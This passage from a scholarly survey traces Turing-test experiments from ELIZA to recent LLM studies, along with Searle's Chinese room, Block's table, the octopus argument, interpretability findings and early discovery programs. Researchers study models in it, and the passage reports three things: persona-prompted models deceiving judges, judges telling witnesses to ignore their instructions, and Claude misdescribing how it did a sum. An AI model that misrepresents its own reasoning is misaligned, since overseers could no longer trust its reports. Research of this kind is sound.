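Weizenbaum called his subjects' reluctance to believe that ELIZA was a machine "a striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves argued in November 2025 that this changed Turing's question from whether a machine could learn enough to pass for a person to whether people could be fooled. Turing expected building such a machine to take about fifty years. Weizenbaum got his result with a program that learned nothing, four years after the gomoku article.

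This is a fair description of ELIZA, but it attributes too much of the change to Weizenbaum. Turing had already made the result depend on the judges when he specified average interrogators and five minutes of questions, and in 1952 he allowed the machine to use tricks. Weizenbaum's test of understanding is also closer to Turing's oral examination than to a contest in deception.

In any game with human judges, a wrong verdict may be due to a good machine or a poor judge. One way to separate the two is to include a program that everyone agrees is poor and see how often judges mistake it for a human. Researchers have used ELIZA for this.

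### Prizes and a thirteen-year-old boy

In 1972 doctors found it hard to distinguish transcripts of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from transcripts of real patients. Regular contests began in 1991, when the businessman Hugh Loebner founded an annual prize. At first each judge could discuss only one topic with each contestant, and ranked the contestants by how human they seemed. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests, and Gonçalves sees Weizenbaum's influence in it. From 1994 the contest offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that convinced half the judges, but none ever did. In 1995 Marvin Minsky called the prize an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign", and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test itself as harmful to AI.

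People often judge such contests by Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. To meet that standard, a program must be mistaken for the human at least 30 per cent of the time. At the 2008 Loebner contest, a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges, one fewer than it needed.

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 10 of 30 judges. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) repeats Jack Copeland's objection that Turing's 70 per cent, the highest rate at which he expected average judges to identify the machine correctly after five minutes, was only a prediction. To pass, a machine had to fool judges as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. Goostman was also presented as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian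 boy, which gave judges an excuse for its poor English and its ignorance. ELIZA's role as a therapist and PARRY's paranoia had excused those programs' failings in the same way.

### The tests with language models

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported three studies from the University of California San Diego in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. Participants took turns as judge and human witness. Temtsin and colleagues used a similar arrangement at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The last column of the table shows how often judges chose the program as the human.

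| Test | Format | Length | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize, 1991–2019 | One witness at a time; from 2004, a program and a person together | Varied, from 5 minutes to over 20 | A small panel each year | No program convinced half the judges |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | A program and a person together | 5 minutes | 30 | 33% |
| San Diego, first two studies | A program and a person together | Up to 5 minutes | 126 students, 158 online workers | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 23%, GPT-4o 21% |
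| San Diego, third study | The same | 15 minutes | 205 online workers | GPT-5 59%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 17% |
| Canterbury, 2025 | The same, with a man-and-woman game for comparison | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 37 | GPT-4-Turbo 3% |

Jones and Bergen released the five-minute results as a preprint in 2025. The journal version of May 2026 reports the same figures and adds the 15-minute study. That study used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the fall from 73 to 59 per cent does not isolate the effect of the extra time.

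LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA allow a better comparison if we count only the online workers in both cases. Judges chose LLaMa-3.1 as the person in 65 per cent of the five-minute games and 56 per cent of the 15-minute ones, and ELIZA in 27 and 17 per cent. Each drop could be due to chance, but we would expect both if more time helps judges. Even with 15 minutes, judges did not pick out the person more often than they would have by guessing when the machine was LLaMa-3.1 or GPT-5.

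Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not identify the person significantly more often than chance. Judges who guessed every time would also produce that result. ELIZA provides a check on this, because judges did reliably better than chance against it and so cannot all have been guessing.

### The persona and the clues

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 scored well only when their instructions included a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the instructions contained only the goal of convincing the interrogator and some facts about the game and recent news. GPT-4o did not have the persona in this trial, so its score of 21 per cent is not comparable with GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. In an earlier test with one witness at a time, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77 per cent of the time.

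| System | Persona | Students | Online workers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |

Both models reached Turing's 30 per cent overall without a persona, but not among the students, who may have identified them in some conversations by asking about campus life. With online workers, even ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points. This suggests that 30 per cent is too low a threshold for us to learn much about a machine that reaches it.

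Jones and Bergen argue that the persona does not spoil the result, since every program needs some instructions and a real person is there for comparison. A persona can excuse a short or ignorant answer, but the machine must still seem more human than the other witness. This is a good defence of the result as a test of the finished system. The persona matters more when we ask what the model itself could do, because the researchers supplied much of the strategy, having tried five prompts on seven models before choosing this one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

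Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing's own examples were arithmetic, chess and poetry. Questions about human experience worked badly, perhaps because models learn from so much text about it. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges who knew more about language models were no more accurate.

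Judges most often cited style, such as a typing error, to explain their verdicts. The more reliable reasons included how a witness handled questions and what the witness didn't know. Several judges correctly picked the person because he didn't know something that any AI would know.

Some people who judged ELIZA to be human said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Many of these judges chose the 1966 program because it didn't write the way they expected an AI to, not because they credited it with understanding. Its 23 per cent is therefore not a measure of the ELIZA effect.

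### Turing's rules more strictly

In a paper published in January 2025, Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and also ran the game with a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games, so the men succeeded 57 per cent of the time. To pass, GPT-4-Turbo would have had to do about as well, but it fooled one interrogator in 37. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims for language models had been exaggerated, and they decline to guess how long a machine would need to have a chance. Jones and Bergen's preprint came out about two months later.

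Time probably does not explain the difference between the two results. Temtsin and colleagues found that longer games were no more likely to end in a correct verdict, and their average game against the machine was slightly shorter than the 15 minutes in San Diego. The model and its instructions are more likely causes. Temtsin and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and instructed it to write formally in at most two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slang that worked for GPT-4.5. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do merely by writing text. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each message, but if nothing in Temtsin and colleagues' software did the same, the speed of the replies may have revealed the machine.

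Jones and Bergen did not run the game with a man and a woman, and used 50 per cent as their pass mark instead. The New Zealand study supports them on this point. Temtsin and colleagues found that their own interrogators' 43 per cent was not significantly different from guessing, and suggested that 50 per cent could replace the longer comparison.

### The best a judge could do

Real judges may overlook clues, so their mistakes do not show how alike people and machines are. Probability theory gives the accuracy that a perfect judge could reach. Schnell (2026) uses this result in *Who Wrote This?* to explain the limits of software that tries to detect AI-written text, and it also applies to a judge who questions one witness.

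Suppose the witness is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and the judge has a fixed way of asking questions. Let P(x) be the probability that a conversation with the person produces the transcript x, and Q(x) the probability that a conversation with the machine does. A perfect judge knows both probabilities and names whichever source was more likely to produce the transcript. Her chance of being right is half the sum, over all possible transcripts, of the larger of P(x) and Q(x).

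The larger of two numbers is half their total plus half the gap between them. The values of P add up to 1 and so do those of Q, so the sum of the larger values is 1 + D, where

D = ½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all transcripts.

D is the *total variation distance* between the two sources, and

best accuracy = ½ × (1 + D).

If the machine produces each transcript as often as people do, D is 0 and even a perfect judge can only guess. If no transcript could come from both, D is 1 and that judge is always right.

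For example, suppose that the judge asks one question, about lunch, and can get only three answers. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Person | Machine | Larger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing yet" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "A sandwich." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A full sentence about a salad | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so D is 0.3 and the best accuracy is 65 per cent. A judge who could put the question to a person and a machine together would choose the witness whose answer was more typical of people, guess when the answers matched, and be right 69.5 per cent of the time. This is one reason it is harder for a machine to pass with a person beside it.

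If a judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the same formula implies that the distance is at least 0.4. A machine could therefore fulfil Turing's forecast while writing quite differently from a person.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games. They were right in only 27 per cent, so anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right in 73. The conversations contained plenty of information about which witness was the machine, but the judges misread it. Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this difficulty but reply that judges might also choose one of two real people more often than the other. Their reply justifies saying that GPT-4.5 passed, but its advantage may not last, because the same slang could count against it once judges learn what a made-up teenager sounds like.

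D also depends on what the judge asks. Schnell points out that an interrogator can choose her next question based on the last answer, whereas a detector has to work with a finished text. Rapaport, borrowing terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing, and the San Diego results are mainly about friendly conversation. Weizenbaum's test, whether the witness can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, would have exposed ELIZA within a few sentences. The same test might still expose a current language model, but only because the model would answer better than the person.

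## Searle's Chinese room and the question of understanding

ELIZA could not draw conclusions from what its users typed, but by the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that could do so with simple stories, and some AI researchers said that these programs understood what they read. The philosopher John Searle replied that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. He granted that the machine might answer perfectly, so better programs cannot refute his argument. Anyone who disagrees has to say what understanding consists of, and may have to consider how a machine produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

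### Stories about restaurants

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used an example to explain what Schank's programs were meant to do. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Almost everyone says he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention eating.

Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson thought that people fill such gaps with *scripts*, stored outlines of familiar events. Their restaurant script had places for a customer, a waitress, a cook, some food and a bill, and listed the usual events in order. A program matched the sentences of a story to events in the script and assumed that the events in between had also happened. Given the story "Ann went to a restaurant. She ordered lobster. She paid and left," it would assume that Ann ate the lobster.

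| Event in the script | In the story? | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Customer enters | Yes | Ann enters the restaurant |
| Customer orders food | Yes | Ann orders lobster |
| Waitress brings food | No | A waitress brings Ann the lobster |
| Customer eats food | No | Ann eats the lobster |
| Customer pays and leaves | Yes | Ann pays and leaves |

If someone asks what Ann ate, the program finds the eating event in its completed list and answers "Lobster". The burned hamburger story is harder because in the usual sequence of events the man would eat the hamburger. The script needs another path from spoiled food to an angry exit without a meal, and the programmers have to think of that path in advance.

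Searle objected to "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand it. He was not complaining about gaps in the scripts, and he had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, by shape alone, and to choose which symbols to hand out in return. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands out answers and the English rules the program, but he knows none of this. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that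 the story is about a hamburger. When the same people give him stories in English, he answers questions about them equally well, and he understands the stories.

In the room Searle does the job of Turing's clerk with the rule book. He carries out every step that a computer would carry out, and doing so does not teach him Chinese. He concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks. In later work he set out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

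1. Programs are formal. Their rules identify symbols by shape, not by meaning.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about something.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The Chinese room is supposed to support step 3. Polanyi held a similar view in 1949, that what he called the semantic function lies outside any formal system.

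David Chalmers later parodied the move to step 4. A recipe is formal too, and form is not sufficient for crumbliness, but following the recipe produces a crumbly cake because baking is a physical process. Running a program is also a physical process. Searle had already offered a reply in 1980. A computer, a man with a rule book and a set of water pipes can all run the same program but have little else in common, so if the program produces understanding, all of them must understand. His argument therefore depends on whether we agree that the man in the room is a case without understanding.

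Searle accepted that machines can think. He said that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. He thought experiments would have to establish whether something made of other materials could have those powers, just as they would have to establish whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll.

Searle presented the argument as one about *intentionality*, the property that thoughts have of being about things, rather than about consciousness. The two are easy to confuse because his evidence is the man's own awareness that the symbols mean nothing to him. But the man is conscious of every symbol he sees and still does not understand them, so being conscious of symbols is not enough for understanding them. The thought experiment does not settle whether something could understand Chinese without being conscious.

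### Systems, robots and water pipes

Searle tried the example on AI researchers and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The *systems reply*, from Berkeley, was that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised all of it and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still would not understand Chinese.

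This does not follow, because a person who runs a process in his head need not share its properties. Suppose the rules are for playing chess, with the moves written in a code. A man who had memorised them could win games without knowing that he was playing chess. John McCarthy made the general point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll, and wrote that everyone agrees Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does if certain other conditions are met.

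Searle had considered this version and replied that the Chinese part of the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the English part knows that the story is about restaurants. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding was that it passed the Turing test, and the adequacy of that test was the point in dispute. His complaint is fair, but he also assumes the point in dispute when he says that the Chinese part knows only about squiggles, because this presupposes that no formal process could amount to knowing what a story is about.

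Searle's objection about stomachs is better. A stomach also processes information at some level of description, and Searle asked what would stop us from saying that it understands. McCarthy's "other conditions" have to exclude the stomach and include the Chinese speaker. Until someone states them, the systems reply shows that Searle has not proved his conclusion, but it gives us no reason to think that the system understands.

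The *robot reply*, from Yale, was an attempt to supply such a condition. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected to hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle pointed out that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

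The concession matters more than the rest of Searle's answer. A defender of the robot can agree that form is not sufficient for content and say that the robot has more than form. Searle shows that the man doesn't know about the robot's connections with the world, but they exist whether or not he does, just as a nerve cell behind the eye is connected to things it has no knowledge of.

The *brain simulator reply*, from Berkeley and MIT, proposed a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who turns valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He said the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

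In a commentary published with Searle's paper, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged this answer by imagining that someone's nerve cells were replaced one by one with chips that pass on exactly the same signals. She would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, she would eventually stop meaning anything by what she said. Searle could accept this, but he would then have to explain what the cells had contributed besides their signals, and he left that for science to discover.

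Other people asked Searle how he knew that anyone else understood Chinese, much as Turing had asked Jefferson about other minds. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he thought we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program explained its behavior. Turing had predicted the same reaction, but saw it as a prejudice.

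### A table with every answer in it

Ned Block also thought that good answers do not prove intelligence, but he argued against only one kind of program. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes in detail a machine that uses the kind of look-up table Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies always make sense, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

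To estimate the size of the table, suppose that a conversation has 1,000 characters and the keyboard has 30 keys. There are then 30^1000 possible strings, or about 10^1477, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block counted sentences instead and arrived at 10^1500. A smaller table would store one reply for each thing the interrogator might type. If she types half of the characters, there are still 30^500 possibilities, or about 10^739.

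Block used chess to explain why it matters how a machine produces its answers. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's answer on the first board, and so on. His moves are brilliant, but once we know his method, we can't learn anything about his intelligence from them. The same is true of the table's answers, because if it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

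Block wrote, however, that if people equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. He also thought that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He concluded only that at least one way of producing sensible answers involves no intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot establish whether a machine is intelligent. This leaves open what, if anything, a more intelligent machine would feel.

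Block answered the objection that nobody could build the table by saying that it only had to be logically possible. That is enough to counter a definition of intelligence. But the table's size supports a claim that is only about machines someone could build, like the one Copeland attributes to Turing, because any such machine that can talk sensibly about whatever comes up must produce its replies from something enormously smaller. The LLaMa-3.1 model that judges in San Diego often mistook for a person has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which fit into about 810 gigabytes. It cannot hold a separate answer for each conversation, so it has to apply what it learned from some texts to others.

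That excludes the table, but not a machine that relies on a large collection of tricks. Block suggested that a smaller table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. Anyone who wants to exclude the tricks too has to examine how the machine works, and so accepts Block's main point.

### The octopus on the cable

Searle assumed for the sake of argument that the machine could answer perfectly. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a machine trained only on text never will. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute had begun two years earlier with a blog post, a response and a very long discussion on Twitter.

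Bender and Koller call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across by using the expression. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. This definition doesn't require feelings, so a machine could in principle satisfy it without being conscious.

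In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It does well while A chats about her day. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it repeats a compliment that B often used, and A supplies the meaning herself, much as ELIZA's users did. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

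Unlike Searle's argument, this one leads to a prediction. Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave the right answer. They argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that had learned only to predict text. They were wrong about that, because GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year as their paper, had also learned only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

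Bender and Koller had already considered whether enough text might make up for the octopus's ignorance. They replied that people always have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the same idea as Block's table, and it has the same weakness. A machine that gives good advice about a catapult nobody has described before is not relying on memorised pairs. Either it has learned some meaning from form, or a machine can give good advice without using meaning or a table.

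Bender and Koller's argument is more convincing about coconuts themselves. Someone who has only read about coconuts may be unable to pick one out from a row of objects. They add that children do not learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and toddlers learn words best when an adult is paying attention to the same thing as they are. But children hear far less language than a model is trained on, so these findings may not apply to models.

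They also limited their claim to systems that learn only from form, and allowed that a model might learn some meaning from pictures, people's reactions, or tests that show what a piece of code does. Developers now use all of these to train chatbots, so the argument no longer covers the systems most people use.

### Peano, bishops and Othello

Some philosophers think that even a model trained only on text can mean something by its words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that its words may refer to things, because reference does not require much knowledge. Saul Kripke's example was the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people have heard only that he discovered certain axioms for arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had in fact discovered first. They are still talking about Peano, because their use of his name goes back through other speakers to him. A model's use of the name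 has a similar history, so it may refer to Peano too.

Rapaport compares a language model to the ant in Hilary Putnam's example, which leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. In both cases, he suggests, only the observer supplies the meaning. The comparison fits ELIZA's replies, when they happened to be apt, better than it fits a language model, because the ant has no connection with Churchill, while the model learned his name from people who were writing about him. Even so, referring to something takes much less than understanding it, since a person can refer to Peano without understanding anything about his axioms.

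Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, had defended a similar theory called conceptual role semantics. The theory works well for a bishop in chess. A player who has lost the piece can use a button instead, because all that makes something a bishop is how it moves and captures. Numbers may be similar, which would explain why arithmetic was a bad example for Bender and Koller. The theory works less well for coconuts, because the word's relations to "palm", "milk" and "husk" don't seem to make up its whole meaning.

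A language model could also have an internal representation of the things its text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the board game Othello. They trained a small network on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. The researchers could work out from the network's internal activity which squares were occupied and by which side. When they altered that activity to match a slightly different position, the network produced moves that were legal in the new position.

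The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), called this work "a compelling demonstration" that language models build models of the world, and was comfortable saying that they understand it to some extent. The experiment refutes the idea that a network trained on form can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But conceptual role works best in cases like Othello, where the list of moves contains everything there is to know about the position.

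### Looking inside language models

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), reserve the term "principled understanding" for a model that no longer depends on separate memorised facts because it has found a mechanism that connects them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that did this. It learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The researchers trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest, so it was in effect a small version of Block's table. After much more training, it got nearly all the others right too. By then it represented each number as an angle and added by combining rotations.

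In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced similar mechanisms in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found activity inside the model that represented Texas, which was not mentioned in the sentence. When they replaced this with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using an intermediate step, as a person would, and had not simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

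To add 36 and 59, the model estimated along one path that the answer was in the nineties and computed along another that the last digit was 5, then combined these to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, which is a correct way to add but not the method it had used.

They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity that handled the ideas of smallness and opposites was the same in all three languages. Searle had said that the English and Chinese parts of the man would have little to do with each other, but in Claude the parts that handle the two languages overlap a great deal. The team warned, however, that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

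None of this would have persuaded Searle. The man in the room could do a language model's multiplications and additions by hand, and he would learn nothing about Texas. But the work would be very different from following a short rule book. The largest LLaMa-3.1 model needs about 810 billion operations for each word or part of a word, so at one operation a second the man would take some 26,000 years to produce one. Nobody has any experience of such a process, so Searle's sense of what is obvious is a poor guide to whether the system understands, though the size of the job doesn't show that it does.

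Experiments like these also provide little evidence about consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that models represent the world, but calls the evidence on consciousness sparse, because it consists of models' reports about themselves, and researchers have no agreed way to measure what lies behind the reports. In another 2025 experiment, Lindsey inserted the activity for a particular concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. A model that can do this has some access to its own internal states, but a machine might have that ability, like the ability to find the capital of Texas, without feeling anything.

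### Right definitions and wrong uses

When a student can define a haiku, we assume she can also recognise one. Turing's oral examination depends on inferences like this, from a few good answers to a general grasp of the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that these inferences work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition and every example wrong, so one good question exposes the mistake. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it may answer that question correctly and still fail on the examples.

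To test whether this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined.

| Task | Answers wrong overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept (guessing gives 50%) | 28% | 24% | 33% |
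| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in the missing word of such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and when asked about the result, it answered that the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and non-examples of the concepts and then judge their own work. On a scale where 0 means the judgments agreed perfectly with the models' earlier output and 1 means agreement no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.03.

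The study is good evidence that a model's correct definition of a concept did not reliably predict whether it could use that concept. It is weaker evidence that the models' mistakes were unlike people's, because the researchers did not give people the same tasks. Some of the tasks were hard, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still miss it in an ordinary story. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates do not describe current models.

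Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer an explanation for such uneven results. We expect a person's abilities to come from a single grasp of the subject, so that someone who can explain a thing can usually also use it. A language model, they argue, is more like a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for one another on a table. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and the others may outweigh a sound one. This fits Claude's two paths through a sum and GPT-4o's failed rhyme, where the model could tell that the word was wrong but did not use that ability when choosing it. On their view, a model understands something to the extent that it has a sound mechanism for it and that mechanism operates when it should and controls the answer.

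Rapaport thinks none of this matters to a judge in Turing's game. The judge sees only the output, and if that is good enough, it makes no difference whether "donkey work" produced it. The verdict depends on how demanding the judge is. "Credulous" judges, who include most of the public, already treat language models as intelligent. "Incredulous" judges have a list of requirements. Rapaport gives eighteen, leaving conscious experience aside. In January 2026 he thought the models failed many of them. For example, he wrote that there was no evidence that the models could make plans that they would carry out themselves.

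There was already some evidence of that. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that it often chose the rhyme word before starting the second line. When they suppressed that word, it wrote a different line that led to another rhyme. The long translation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September was a much larger piece of planned work. Rapaport had warned that such lists go out of date quickly. He had also relied on output alone, but a reader who sees only the finished couplet cannot tell whether the writer planned the rhyme or found it by chance.

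Rapaport and Block disagree less than they seem to. Someone watching Jones play chess is entitled to think him brilliant until she learns about the other board, and Rapaport is describing her before she learns about it. But many people who rely on a machine's answers need to do more than judge the answers it has already given. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. The model scored 95 per cent on a test of diagnosis, but it could have done so by picking up superficial cues in the questions, and she is asking about this patient because the case is unusual. She needs to know whether the model understands how the disease causes the symptoms or has only learned which words tend to go together, but she doesn't need to know whether it feels anything.

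## Programs built to make scientific discoveries

Most scientists want to explain things as well as predict them. From the mid-1960s a few American researchers wrote programs to look for rules and laws, and reported that the programs had made discoveries in chemistry, mathematics and physics. Critics answered that people had done the difficult part in advance. A discovery involves framing the problem (which includes deciding what to measure), finding a pattern in the measurements, and recognising that the pattern matters, and different people can do these jobs.

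### Reading broken molecules

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965. The program worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records how many charged pieces of each mass it collects.

A compound with five carbon atoms, ten hydrogens and one oxygen has a mass of 86. If a chemist knows that it is a ketone, meaning that the oxygen shares a double bond with a carbon inside the chain, it can have one of three structures. These ketones tend to break on either side of the carbon bonded to the oxygen, and the charged piece usually keeps both atoms.

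| Ketone | Structure | Masses of the main pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2-pentanone | CH3–CO–CH2CH2CH3 | 43 and 71 |
| 3-pentanone | CH3CH2–CO–CH2CH3 | 57, from either side |
| 3-methyl-2-butanone | CH3–CO–CH(CH3)2 | 43 and 71 |

The carbon and oxygen have a combined mass of 28 and are in both pieces, so the two masses always add up to 86 + 28 = 114. DENDRAL's rule for ketones looked for such pairs. A strong peak at 57 points to 3-pentanone. Peaks at 43 and 71 leave two candidates, but only 2-pentanone also produces a piece of mass 58, when a hydrogen atom moves from the far end of the chain.

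Larger molecules have far too many possible structures to compare by hand. DENDRAL could generate every arrangement of the atoms that the formula allowed, leaving out whole classes that the spectrum excluded, then predict a spectrum for each remaining structure and rank the structures. It could identify estriol, a hormone with 18 carbon atoms, this way. But chemists had given it the rules about where molecules break.

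Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, looked for such rules itself. It started from known molecules and their spectra, and worked out which breaks could have produced each peak. It then searched for a description of the bonds that broke, beginning with a very general one and adding details about the neighbouring atoms as long as they improved the fit. In 1976 Bruce Buchanan and colleagues published its rules for three families of steroids in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Chemists previously had no rules for these families, so the rules were among the first new results from a program to appear in a scientific journal.

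The rules were new and useful, but narrow. Chemists had posed the question of which bonds break, picked families of similar molecules, and decided which kinds of break and transfer the program could consider. Like Samuel's checkers program, Meta-DENDRAL picked out what mattered from possibilities that people had described.

### From lists to prime numbers

Douglas Lenat's AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and operations on them, and some 250 heuristics for making new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It had no data and no specific problem to solve. It kept a list of possible tasks and always did the one with the highest rating.

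AM arrived at numbers in a series of steps. It had a definition of equality for lists, which says that two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal too. Without the condition about first items, the definition tests only whether two lists have the same length. AM then searched for a way to turn this new relation back into equality. It replaced every item with the same symbol, so that (A, B, A) and (X, Y, Z) both became (T, T, T). Two lists have the same length exactly when their replacements are equal. These rows of Ts behave like whole numbers, and Lenat gave them that name.

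Joining two rows gives addition. AM also arrived at multiplication and, by reversing it, at divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, which here meant numbers with very few divisors.

| Number of divisors | Numbers up to 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
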